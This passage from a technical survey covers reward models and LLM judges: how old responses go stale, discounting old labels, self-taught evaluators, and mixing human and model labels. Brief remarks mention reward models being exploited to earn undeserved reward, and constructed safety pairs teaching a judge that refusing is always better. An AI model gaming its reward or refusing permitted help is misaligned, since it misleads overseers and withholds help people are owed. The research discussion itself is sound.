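The groups differ in strength, but only roughly in age. Ministral-8B is in the weak group although it came out in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the strong group. The experiment therefore offers little support for choosing data by date alone. Recent responses from a small model might help less than older ones from a large model. The experiment also cannot show how many months a dataset stays useful, because the nine models span only June 2024 to March 2025 and none has more than 70 billion parameters.

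Both collections have checkable answers, so these tests don't measure how quickly a judge of chat, safety or fiction goes stale. Even within maths, the pairs come only from questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because each pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Reward models whose target keeps moving

Well before chatbots, researchers had noticed old responses distorting evaluation. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) gathered nine datasets in which people had marked whether machine-written summaries were factually consistent with their sources. Many of the summaries came from early systems, which made obvious errors that newer systems no longer made. Success on such data is weak evidence that an error detector works on modern summaries, so the paper split the datasets by type of summariser.

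Responses shift fastest when a reward model guides training, because the model being trained changes with every step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how a fixed reward model becomes less reliable during training, and addresses this by giving it the changing model's internal state. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the latest responses. In its experiments, this sped up training and gave better results on a separate test than using the reward model without adaptation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also uses current responses, but the reward model itself sorts them into good and bad after filtering out the ambiguous ones. This filter could miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

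An evaluator can stay accurate on responses it was not calibrated on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 of the model's answers against a key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, so the model did not learn to earn undeserved reward. The judge would score a random right answer higher than a random wrong one about 96% of the time. However, 100 steps with one small model is a mild shift compared with a new generation of models.

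Developers with enough annotators can avoid much of the problem by collecting responses continuously. For Llama 3's image tasks, people compared outputs from a pool of the best recent models, and the team updated the pool every week, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

### New labels on old responses

Having a current model recheck an old dataset can correct wrong labels, but it does not fix response shift, because the dataset still lacks examples of the mistakes that strong models make. In the shelf-life study, every label on the weak responses already matched the answer key. A perfect labeller would return the same labels, so a judge trained on them would still be up to 7.6 points worse on strong responses than a judge trained on fresh responses.

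*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why even unlimited labels on old responses may not lead to the best possible model. If a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, training finds the best approximation for the responses in the dataset, which is generally not the best one for later responses. Similarly, if you fit a straight line to one part of a curve, more points from that part determine the line more precisely but don't make it fit the rest.

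Relabelling does help when the original labels were wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by the average difference in score between the chosen and the rejected response, and treated the lowest 10% as mostly mislabelled. Reversing those labels, without changing the responses, reduced the harm they did to the reward model.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well successive versions of the same models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. With the prompt held fixed, newer versions were not consistently better, and some made mistakes that their predecessors had not. It therefore makes sense to check a sample of new labels against trusted ones before replacing all the old labels.

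Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the data around them. They worked with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They split each training set in half, trained a small reward model on the original labels of one half, and used it to relabel the other. A larger model then learned from the relabelled half. This is called weak-to-strong training, and researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model gives a probability instead of a plain verdict. If it puts the chance that A is better at q and the strong model puts it at p, the loss is

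−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q.

On new examples from the same dataset, the larger model came within 1.0 point, on average, of the ceiling set by training on the original labels. On the other datasets in the same category, it fell 6.4 points short. Only about 1.2 of those points were due to the weak labels, and the other 5.2 would have remained even with the original labels on the same examples.

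These datasets differ in their prompts, annotator instructions and response styles, so the 5.2 points do not measure response shift alone. The "original" labels in UltraFeedback also came from a model rather than from people. The result still suggests that a developer who tests an evaluator only on held-out examples from its own training set will overestimate how well it works on other data.

Le and colleagues reduce the gap by changing the training instead of the data. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the strong model when its internal representation of a response moves too far from what it was before training, on the theory that narrow training overwrites generally useful features. ANCHOR cut the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points and added about 14% to training time in a typical run. With ANCHOR, a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback beat its weak teacher by 4.4 points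 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, up from 0.6. But a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points worse than its weak teacher on the Anthropic data.

### When the standard changes

When people's preferences change, the old responses may be perfectly usable while the labels on them are out of date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed discounting labels by age. They multiply the usual DPO loss for each example by

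γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the time step of the label, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and the present at step 101, a label from step 100 has full weight and one from step 51 has a weight of 0.95^49, or about 8%.

In a test of this, two reward models labelled the responses in UltraFeedback, one before a change point and the other after it. The labels changed and the responses did not, the reverse of the shelf-life study. If the change comes at step 81 of 100 and the two reward models disagree on 90% of the pairs, then 80% of the data carries old labels, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all labels contradict the current standard. Ordinary DPO weights every label equally, so it learns the old standard. Discounting older labels with γ = 0.95 reduces their share of the total weight to about 35%. The contradictory labels then have 0.35 × 0.9, or about 32%, of the weight,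 and the model learns the current standard.

In such extreme cases, discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by as much as 20 points. It roughly matched ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the UltraFeedback pairs or fewer, and it did no harm when preferences had not changed. In another test, survey answers moved gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting was over 60% accurate, and standard methods were around 55% accurate. Putting the date in the prompt so that the model could infer the trend made little difference.

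Real preferences seldom reverse on this scale, and the Chatbot Arena votes showed no sign of it. *PEARL* (2026), a method for cases where only some users change their minds, also relies on simulated reversals. In one test, three-quarters of users gradually reversed their preferences and then stopped changing, and PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has the reward model adjust to new preferences from examples supplied when it is used. It also considers how long people took to choose, because choices alone may not reveal their preferences. Its experiments include both real human decisions and synthetic ones.

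More basically, people may change their answers without changing their standards. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions within about two weeks. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers around 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved several trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, and others seemed to vary at random. Models that predicted the least stable participants' choices had error rates 5–16% higher than models for stable participants, and became less accurate over time.

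Rating chatbot answers presents the same difficulty as kidney allocation, though the tasks are very different. If someone reverses a label because they are tired, giving more weight to the later label adds noise. Discounting by age also treats every subject alike, so a correct maths label from two years ago loses as much influence as an obsolete safety label of the same age.

Changes to written guidelines are easier to handle because the developer knows what changed and when, and can relabel only the affected examples. But the old responses may still limit what an evaluator can learn from the new labels. For example, an old safety pair might contain a flat refusal and a harmful answer. If the new guideline requires careful partial help, neither response provides it. Relabelling can record which of the two is less bad, but someone has to collect a new response to show the evaluator what a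 good answer looks like.

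## Judges trained without human judgements

Models can write new responses very cheaply, but someone still has to label them. Developers can avoid that expense by making each pair of responses so that one is better by design. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge this way at Meta, partly because human judgements of older models' responses go out of date. The Self-Taught Evaluator scored higher on RewardBench than a judge they trained on human labels, but the comparison is less clear than it looks.

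### The training loop

Suppose a user asks, "My train leaves at 14:10 and the station is 35 minutes away. When should I leave home to get there 10 minutes early?" This question would go through the following steps.

1. **Select instructions.** The team started with WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots. They had the model Mixtral 8x22B sort these by type and kept 20,582 that it classed as reasoning, expecting them to be challenging. The train question would qualify.
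2. **Write a good response.** Mixtral answers as usual: "Leave at 13:25."
3. **Write a worse response.** Mixtral changes the question to a related one with a different meaning, such as "My train leaves at 14:10 and takes 35 minutes. When will I arrive if it runs 10 minutes late?" It then answers the new question: "You will arrive at 14:55." The reply is fluent and correctly calculated, but useless to the original user, so the label is that "13:25" is better.
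4. **Sample critiques.** The current judge sees the original question with both responses and writes 15 critiques, each ending in a verdict. Suppose nine prefer "13:25" and six prefer "14:55".
5. **Keep a critique that matches the label.** The team picks one of the nine at random. If all 15 had been wrong, they would have discarded the pair.
6. **Retrain.** They train Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the seed model, to reproduce the critiques they kept. Every round starts again from the seed model, so errors in one judge's weights don't carry over directly to the next.
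7. **Repeat.** The new judge writes the next set of critiques. It should get more pairs right, which makes more of them available for training.

In the first round, Mixtral wrote both the critiques and the responses, so the judge was not entirely "self-taught". When Llama wrote both, the first-round judge scored 81.4 on RewardBench rather than 83.9.

The team also tried replacing step 3 with a direct request for a bad answer, but the resulting judge scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions. A likely reason is that deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot, whereas the answer to an altered question is written as a real attempt to answer a different question.

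### The comparison with HelpSteer2

The seed model scored 75.4 on RewardBench. Five rounds of training raised this to 88.3, and taking the majority verdict of 32 critiques raised it to 88.7. The headline comparison is with a judge trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples from HelpSteer2, which scored 85.6. But that judge had only one round of training. Wang and colleagues also ran the loop for longer on the human labels:

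| Round | Constructed pairs | HelpSteer2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 88.3 | Not reported |

Human labels were ahead for the first two rounds, and constructed pairs finished 1.3 points ahead instead of 2.7. For comparison, the Self-Taught Evaluator's score varied between 88.3 and 88.9 when the random order of the responses changed.

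The lead also comes from a single part of the benchmark:

| RewardBench category | Seed model | Constructed pairs, round 5 | HelpSteer2, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 |

Without Chat Hard, the human-trained judge would be slightly ahead, with an average of 90.3 against 89.7. Chat Hard suits the Self-Taught Evaluator's method unusually well, because many of the wrong responses in it answer a similar but different instruction, which is the same flaw the evaluator trained on. This can't fully explain the evaluator's advantage on Chat Hard, since coding pairs from WildChat did not improve its score there.

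The experiment also changes much more than the source of the labels. The constructed set began with about twice as many examples, all of them reasoning questions, and its responses came from a different model. Even the human labels needed some processing. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored each response on five qualities, which the team combined using NVIDIA's recommended weights:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

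The response with the higher total counted as better. A fairer test of label sources would have people label the constructed pairs, or would construct pairs from HelpSteer2's own prompts. The form of the evaluator matters too. NVIDIA's reward model, which also used Llama-3-70B and HelpSteer2, scored 88.8, slightly higher than the Self-Taught Evaluator with majority voting.

"Without human annotation" is true only of this stage of training. People wrote the WildChat instructions, and the developers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct had already used human preferences to train it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a capable seed model that is already reasonably aligned with human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that such a model can become a much better judge without further human labels, but not that the earlier human labels were unnecessary.

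The gains were also smaller on tests that measure agreement with people. On MT-Bench, agreement with human verdicts rose from 77.8% to 78.9% after five rounds. On HelpSteer2's validation set, consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. The team did not report how the HelpSteer2-trained judge performed on either test.

### Changing the source and the mixture

To see which data helped, the team trained first-round judges on four kinds of pairs. The table shows their RewardBench scores.

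| Pairs | What decided the label | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | – | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Human preference | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K, school maths | Answer key | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| WildChat, coding | Altered instruction | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| WildChat, reasoning | Altered instruction | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

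Each source tended to help most with related questions, but coding pairs also raised the safety score by 16 points, almost as much as human labels about harmful responses did. Coding requests can hardly have taught the judge what is harmful. The training more likely helped it apply what it had already learned, much of it probably from earlier human feedback.

Mixing constructed pairs with HelpSteer2 made little difference. Five mixtures, with ratios of constructed to human data from 5:1 to 1:5, scored between 83.3 and 85.8 with no clear pattern, and HelpSteer2 alone scored 85.6. The team also trained a judge on HelpSteer2 first and had it write the critiques for the constructed pairs. The first round then scored 87.0 and the second 86.6, so the human labels helped early on but did not clearly raise the final score.

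### EvalPlanner and J1

Later work kept the constructed labels but changed how the judge learns from them. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused 17,588 of the WildChat pairs to train a judge called EvalPlanner, and added 4,141 pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems. The labels for the WildChat pairs come from the altered instruction, and those for the maths pairs come from an answer key.

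EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan from the question alone, then follows it to judge both responses. For each pair, it sampled five plans and carried out each one eight times, four in each order of the responses. DPO then trained the judge to favour the attempts that reached the right verdict. A first round on 5,000 pairs gave a RewardBench score of 92.3, and a second round on the remaining pairs, with critiques from the improved judge, raised it to 93.9. A single round on all the pairs gave only 92.5, so fresh critiques helped more than extra pairs.

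Saha and colleagues point out that EvalPlanner beat judges trained on far more data, much of it human-labelled. SFR-Judge, for example, scored 92.7 with 680,000 training pairs. But other teams built those judges using different training methods, and the researchers did not train EvalPlanner on human labels for comparison. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of what the labels contribute. With only 2,500 maths questions, the same method raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 84.0 to 90.5 on RewardBench, most of which does not involve maths. Like the coding result, this suggests that the training mainly draws out an ability to judge that the model already has.

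*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used EvalPlanner's constructed data, about 22,000 pairs, for reinforcement learning. One version rewarded the judge only if it was right with the responses in both orders, which raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0% to 45.4%. Because J1 and EvalPlanner share their training data, comparing them is a reasonable test of the training method. On PPE, J1 scored 69.6 and EvalPlanner 67.9 at 70 billion parameters, and the gap was wider at 8 billion (59.8 against 54.1).

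The larger J1 improved much more at recognising correct answers than at predicting human votes:

| Evaluator | Correctness | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| J1, 8B | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| J1, 70B | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 66.7 | 68.3 |

The last row is a reward model trained on 237,000 pairs, from a project that Whitehouse and colleagues describe as relying on human-annotated preferences. It predicted human votes better than J1, despite being less than half the size, but was worse at recognising correct answers. This is what one would expect if training on constructed pairs mainly helps a judge recognise correct answers, while training on human-labelled pairs helps it predict people's preferences, but the two evaluators differ in too many other ways to credit the labels alone. J1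 also relied on some human labels, since the team chose which version to keep by its score on RewardBench. The ICLR 2026 version of *J1* adds a 32-billion-parameter judge, again trained only on synthetic data, that beats OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

### A judge of answers about images

At the same conference, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The judge began as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which generated all the responses and critiques.

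The source of the label depends on the question. For captions and other long answers, the model writes two responses and inserts errors into one, as FARE's developers did with software calls. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer is labelled right and a random different answer is labelled wrong. The most common answer can be mistaken, so this is a model-generated label.

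Over four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of this kind, rose from 38.3% to 53.8%. That is about the same as the 90-billion-parameter Llama (53.9%) and below GPT-4o (62.4%). Lin and colleagues did not train a version on human preferences, so their results show that the method works but not how it compares with training on human labels.

The researchers compared judges trained on majority votes with judges trained on the real answer keys. The majority-vote judges scored 8.6% higher on one benchmark's reasoning questions and 9.5% higher on another's questions about image content. Part of the reason is that more majority-vote pairs survived the filtering, and cutting that set to the size of the other reduced its lead. The researchers suggest that a judge can choose the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, but this is also true with majority-vote pairs, so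 the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

### Labels that are wrong or too easy

An answer to an altered instruction is not always worse. Wang and colleagues give an example from their training data in which a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses use the same formula and reach 35%, but one calls this the "percentage difference" and the other the "percentage increase". In the critique, the first response scores 24 out of 25 and the second 23, on the grounds that "percentage difference" is more specific. If anything, "percentage increase" is the better term, because the formula divides by the starting value and so gives an increase. Training on this pair teaches the judge to prefer a response because of one term, which may be the wrong one.

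In other pairs the worse response is far too easy to spot. Lin and colleagues illustrate their method with a description of a busy downtown with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys. The damaged version describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. A vision model is unlikely to make all those mistakes about one photograph. Training on such pairs may not help a judge notice the subtle early errors that Zhou and colleagues found in strong models' maths. Sampling wrong solutions from a real model avoids this problem, but it requires questions with known answers.

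One remedy is to have another model check each constructed pair. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* starts with a labelled response and has DeepSeek-V3.2 write a second one that should receive the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders. If its verdict doesn't match the intended label, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed limit. Across six criteria, such as correctness and safety, adding the accepted pairs to the original labelled data raised a small judge's average score from 87.9 to 90.4. The training set sizes imply that 1% to 15% of responses never got an acceptable partner, with the largest share for correctness. Some of these were presumably cases that DeepSeek-R1 had difficulty judging.

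### Which pairs survive the filter

The Self-Taught Evaluator's training discards a pair if none of the 15 critiques reaches the right verdict. If each critique is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^15.

The filter has a 46% chance of removing a pair that the judge nearly always gets wrong (p = 0.05), but only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of removing one where the judge is guessing (p = 0.5). So it mostly removes pairs that the judge nearly always gets wrong, which are the most useful for training it. It keeps nearly every pair where the judge is guessing, along with a critique that reached the right verdict by luck. The filter also can't be relied on to catch bad labels, because two equally good responses, like those about the percentage, will almost always yield at least one critique that agrees with the label.

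Other methods handle this differently but also lose the hardest cases. EvalPlanner leaves out any pair that the judge never gets right during training. J1 uses reinforcement learning, which needs no explicit rule to exclude such pairs. If all of J1's critiques of a pair are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from that pair. *RightDiff* keeps only pairs that its judge gets right in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes the hardest and easiest pairs.

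Lin and colleagues require correct verdicts in both orders, which lets in fewer lucky guesses but shrinks the training set. Only 19% of the possible training data passed at first, rising to 43% by the fourth round. The increase shows that the loop gradually reaches harder material, but more than half of the data was still excluded when improvement levelled off. A stronger model could write critiques for the excluded pairs, though the judge would then no longer be teaching itself.

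### Taste and safety

Altering instructions and inserting errors can't determine which of two good poems is more moving, or how much detail to give someone asking about a dangerous chemical.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The Self-Taught Evaluator's safety score rose by 22 points without any safety data. The image judge's rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, and its developers had not prompted the model to write harmful or biased responses for the training pairs. The difference may come from the seed models, since training can only draw out an ability to recognise harmful content if the model already has it.

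Constructed safety pairs can also teach a judge a crude rule. In one example from *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation*, the question is "How do I pickpocket a stranger?" The advice in the original response, labelled unsafe, is to stand within 10 feet of the person while they are looking away, which sounds like advice for a video game. The constructed safe response is a flat refusal. The two responses are meant to differ only in safety, but they also differ in length, tone and subject. A judge could learn from them that refusing is always better, a standard OpenAI has moved away from.

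Where there is no answer key, a model's labels can be tested for consistency with each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for the set of labels a model finds most coherent. The researchers used such labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding, where answer keys and tests could make up for the weaker results. For taste or safety, this study makes a more direct comparison with human data than any of the constructed-pair studies.

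*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same algorithm to moral judgements. Its reward model was 71.3–75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. Coherent labels can still be wrong if the model's opinions are consistently wrong. *ConsistRM* (2026), which presents another method of training on a model's agreement with itself, warns that such training can overfit to noisy labels or reward the model for exploiting them.

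### Making new pairs for each new model

Despite these weaknesses, constructed pairs have the important advantage of being easier to update than human labels. When better models appear, a developer can give them the same instructions and rebuild the whole dataset without hiring anyone. Lin and colleagues hope for a judge that evolves alongside the models it assesses.

For maths, the shelf-life study by Singh and colleagues is good evidence that refreshing the pairs would help. No comparable experiment exists for pairs made by altering instructions. For those pairs, EvalPlanner and J1 both reused the WildChat responses that Mixtral generated for the Self-Taught Evaluator in 2024, even when the judge started from the newer Llama 3.3.

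A new responding model won't necessarily produce better training pairs. The Self-Taught Evaluator, for example, scored lower with Llama's responses and critiques. A stronger model may also be better at writing subtly wrong answers, which would make the pairs more realistic but cause the judge to get more of them wrong. When the standard for a good response changes, new pairs will still reflect the old standard until someone changes the instructions for generating them.

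## Experiments that combine human and model labels

To measure what a human label adds, researchers need response pairs labeled by both people and a model, so they can swap one label for the other while keeping the questions and responses the same. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs labeled by both people and GPT-4. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Hybrid Preferences* to work out which pairs are worth having a person label.

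### Choosing which pairs go to people

Every pair in MultiPref can take either label, so the number of possible mixtures is 2 to the power of 10,461. Nobody can train a reward model on each. The team's method, HyPER, tries a sample of mixtures and predicts how the others would do:

1. Describe each pair by features such as the length of the prompt, the similarity of the two responses and the complexity of the request.
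2. Build many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, train a reward model on each, and record its RewardBench score.
3. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from how many pairs of each kind went to people.
4. Simulate new mixtures, predict their scores without training anything, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

The regression uses counts, so it doesn't require checking whether a particular label is right. Suppose reward models tend to score a point higher when people label 1,000 moderately complex prompts, but no higher when people label 1,000 simple ones. HyPER will then send the moderately complex prompts to people and the simple ones to GPT-4. The squared terms allow the benefit to level off or reverse as the number of human-labeled prompts grows.

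On RewardBench, the chosen mixtures beat purely human and purely model labels by 7–13%. In *Hybrid preferences*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Miranda (2024) reports that a mixture with human labels on about 37% of MultiPref, or some 3,900 pairs, was enough to beat human labels on all of it. The results were similar on HelpSteer2, Chatbot Arena votes and AlpacaFarm, which is some evidence that the predictor generalizes beyond one dataset.

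If a mixture beats all-human labels, some of GPT-4's labels must have been better training data than people's labels on the same pairs. But HyPER selects mixtures for a high RewardBench score, so part of the 7–13% advantage may come from fitting that benchmark. The advantage was 2–3% when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, and this smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a developer would gain.

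People helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person, while the most complex may be at least as hard for people as for the model. The range of prompts where people help most will have shifted since GPT-4, because newer models can judge harder material. Refitting the predictor to find the new range would again require both a human and a model label on each of thousands of pairs. HyPER therefore saves money only on datasets labeled after the one used to fit it.

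### How Skywork-Reward-V2 built its training set

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used a small number of human labels to curate a much larger set of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. The pairs already had labels, so most of the work was deciding which labels to trust.

1. **Describe the pairs.** Language models record the type of task and how objective and controversial the choice is. They also list the qualities a good answer needs and write a short guideline for judging the pair.
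2. **Make gold labels.** People check and label some of the pairs, starting from a seed set of 80,000. They also correct the descriptions.
3. **Train and test a reward model.** It trains on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled, and the gold pairs show where it goes wrong.
4. **Retrieve similar pairs.** For each gold pair, the system looks for pairs like it in the unchecked pool. If the reward model chose the wrong response, it retrieves eight. If the model chose the right one with probability p, it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A hesitant 0.6 brings in four new pairs and a confident 0.95 brings in one.
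5. **Label them with human examples.** Several language models judge each new pair after reading up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each model votes repeatedly, and the system then combines the models' verdicts.
6. **Repeat.** Eight rounds of this produced about 1 million pairs.
7. **Filter the rest automatically.** Two reward models check the remaining pairs. One is the best model from the eight rounds, and the other, the gold reward model, learned only from human-verified pairs. Where the best model disagrees with an existing label, language models judge the pair again. A label has to agree with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the language models.

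The final set contains 26 million pairs. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them, or less than 2%. The annotators' reported pace suggests the number was only 80,000 to 120,000.

Models also contributed substantially to these human labels. Annotators could consult search engines and leading chatbots. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they used a language model to run code and see whether it worked. For many objective questions, a model marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it, but the annotator still had to make the final decision.

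The pipeline puts better labels on old responses, so it does not address response shift. The team first tried having models write new responses to the collected prompts, but could not afford to do so at this scale.

### What the human labels contributed

The researchers measured the value of human guidance by repeating the eight rounds with only a reward model and unguided language models as filters. They also tried returning the discarded pairs to the training set with their labels reversed. The table shows the average benchmark scores of the resulting reward models.

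| Training data after eight rounds | Discarded pairs left out | Discarded pairs reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 | – |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the discarded pairs were left out and 8.5 points when they were restored with their labels reversed. Reversing the labels added 4.0 points with guidance but only 0.3 without it. So when the guided pipeline rejected a label, the opposite label was usually right, but a rejection by unguided models was much weaker evidence for the opposite label. The comparison may understate the human contribution, because the unguided version filtered pairs that the full pipeline had gathered with the help of gold labels.

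A direct check of the final filter gave a similar result. Annotators looked at samples of the labels it kept and the labels it reversed:

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

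The gold reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, was a better filter than the best model from the eight rounds, which was trained on the much larger set of silver pairs. The people checking the filter may have followed the same guidelines as those who made the gold labels, which could have favored the gold model.

Adding more data did not make up for a lack of filtering. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the seed data gave a reward model no better than one trained on the seed data alone. But about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

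The researchers broke the steps down further in the first round, where experiments were affordable. Filtering by unguided language models added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people raised the score 2.3 points above the seed model's. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

Taken alone, these numbers suggest that people are simply better labellers than models. Another ablation complicates this. The same annotators worked on three comparable sets of pairs, with different amounts of help:

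| How people labelled the pairs | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (seed model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| With the model-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
| With search and language models as well | 74.2 |

Annotators working unaided added 0.4 points. This gain is uncertain because the three sets had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before any relabelling. Most of the benefit of human labelling came from people working with guidelines and tools. An organisation whose annotators see only the two responses they are comparing is unlikely to get Skywork's improvement.

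Agreement with the gold labels followed much the same pattern. On objective questions, unguided models agreed with the gold labels 75% of the time, people without language models 81%, and models that had human guidance and similar gold examples 93%. On subjective questions, the rates were 63%, 76% and 84%, respectively. People produced the gold labels with help from language models, which probably favours the methods that also used models.

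Two features of the project limit how far its results apply. The pipeline gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped those that annotators could not decide, so its results provide little evidence about matters of taste. The language models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude 4 Sonnet, and the team could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for large-scale labelling. Today's models would probably need less help with facts and code.

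### Aiming human effort at likely mistakes

Skywork's gold pairs reveal where a reward model is weak, but someone has to label them first. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes using only the model's labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The researchers then rank the pairs by

r(response labelled better) − r(response labelled worse).

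A large positive difference means the label fits a pattern the reward model found throughout the data. A difference near zero suggests the pair fits no clear pattern, and a negative difference means the label contradicts what the model learned from the other pairs. RLTHF automatically reverses the most strongly contradicted labels and sends people the labels ranked just above them.

The next round trains a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the model-labelled pairs whose labels agreed with the previous reward model's. It excludes the doubtful pairs in between. To save effort, these rounds use only a quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round, or 1% of the whole. The final reward model then labels the full dataset. For the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, labelling 6% by hand means about 9,700 human labels.

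With that many human labels, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers also added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. Targeted labels improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random ones on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that random labels raised it by only about 1 and 2 points, respectively.

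The advantage was smaller when the labels were used to train a chat model. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the chat model's answers to those of a model without preference training.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
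| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

An ablation shows that choosing the right pairs for humans to label is not enough. Starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% when human labels were used but not repeated and the doubtful pairs were kept. A few thousand correct labels can evidently have little effect when wrong labels greatly outnumber them, even if each corrects a real mistake.

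RLTHF's experiments involved no annotators. The "human" labels came with the datasets, but the researchers trained a reward model on them, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as ground truth. Many of the reversals were probably right, since chat models trained on the reversed labels did better than those trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF). But labels corrected this way are unusually easy for another reward model to learn, and RLTHF relies on a reward model to find errors. Real annotators would also make mistakes, especially on the doubtful pairs RLTHF sends them. Targeting the labels probably does work better than choosing them at random, but the 89.6% accuracy is likely to be optimistic.

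### Correcting a model's average mistake

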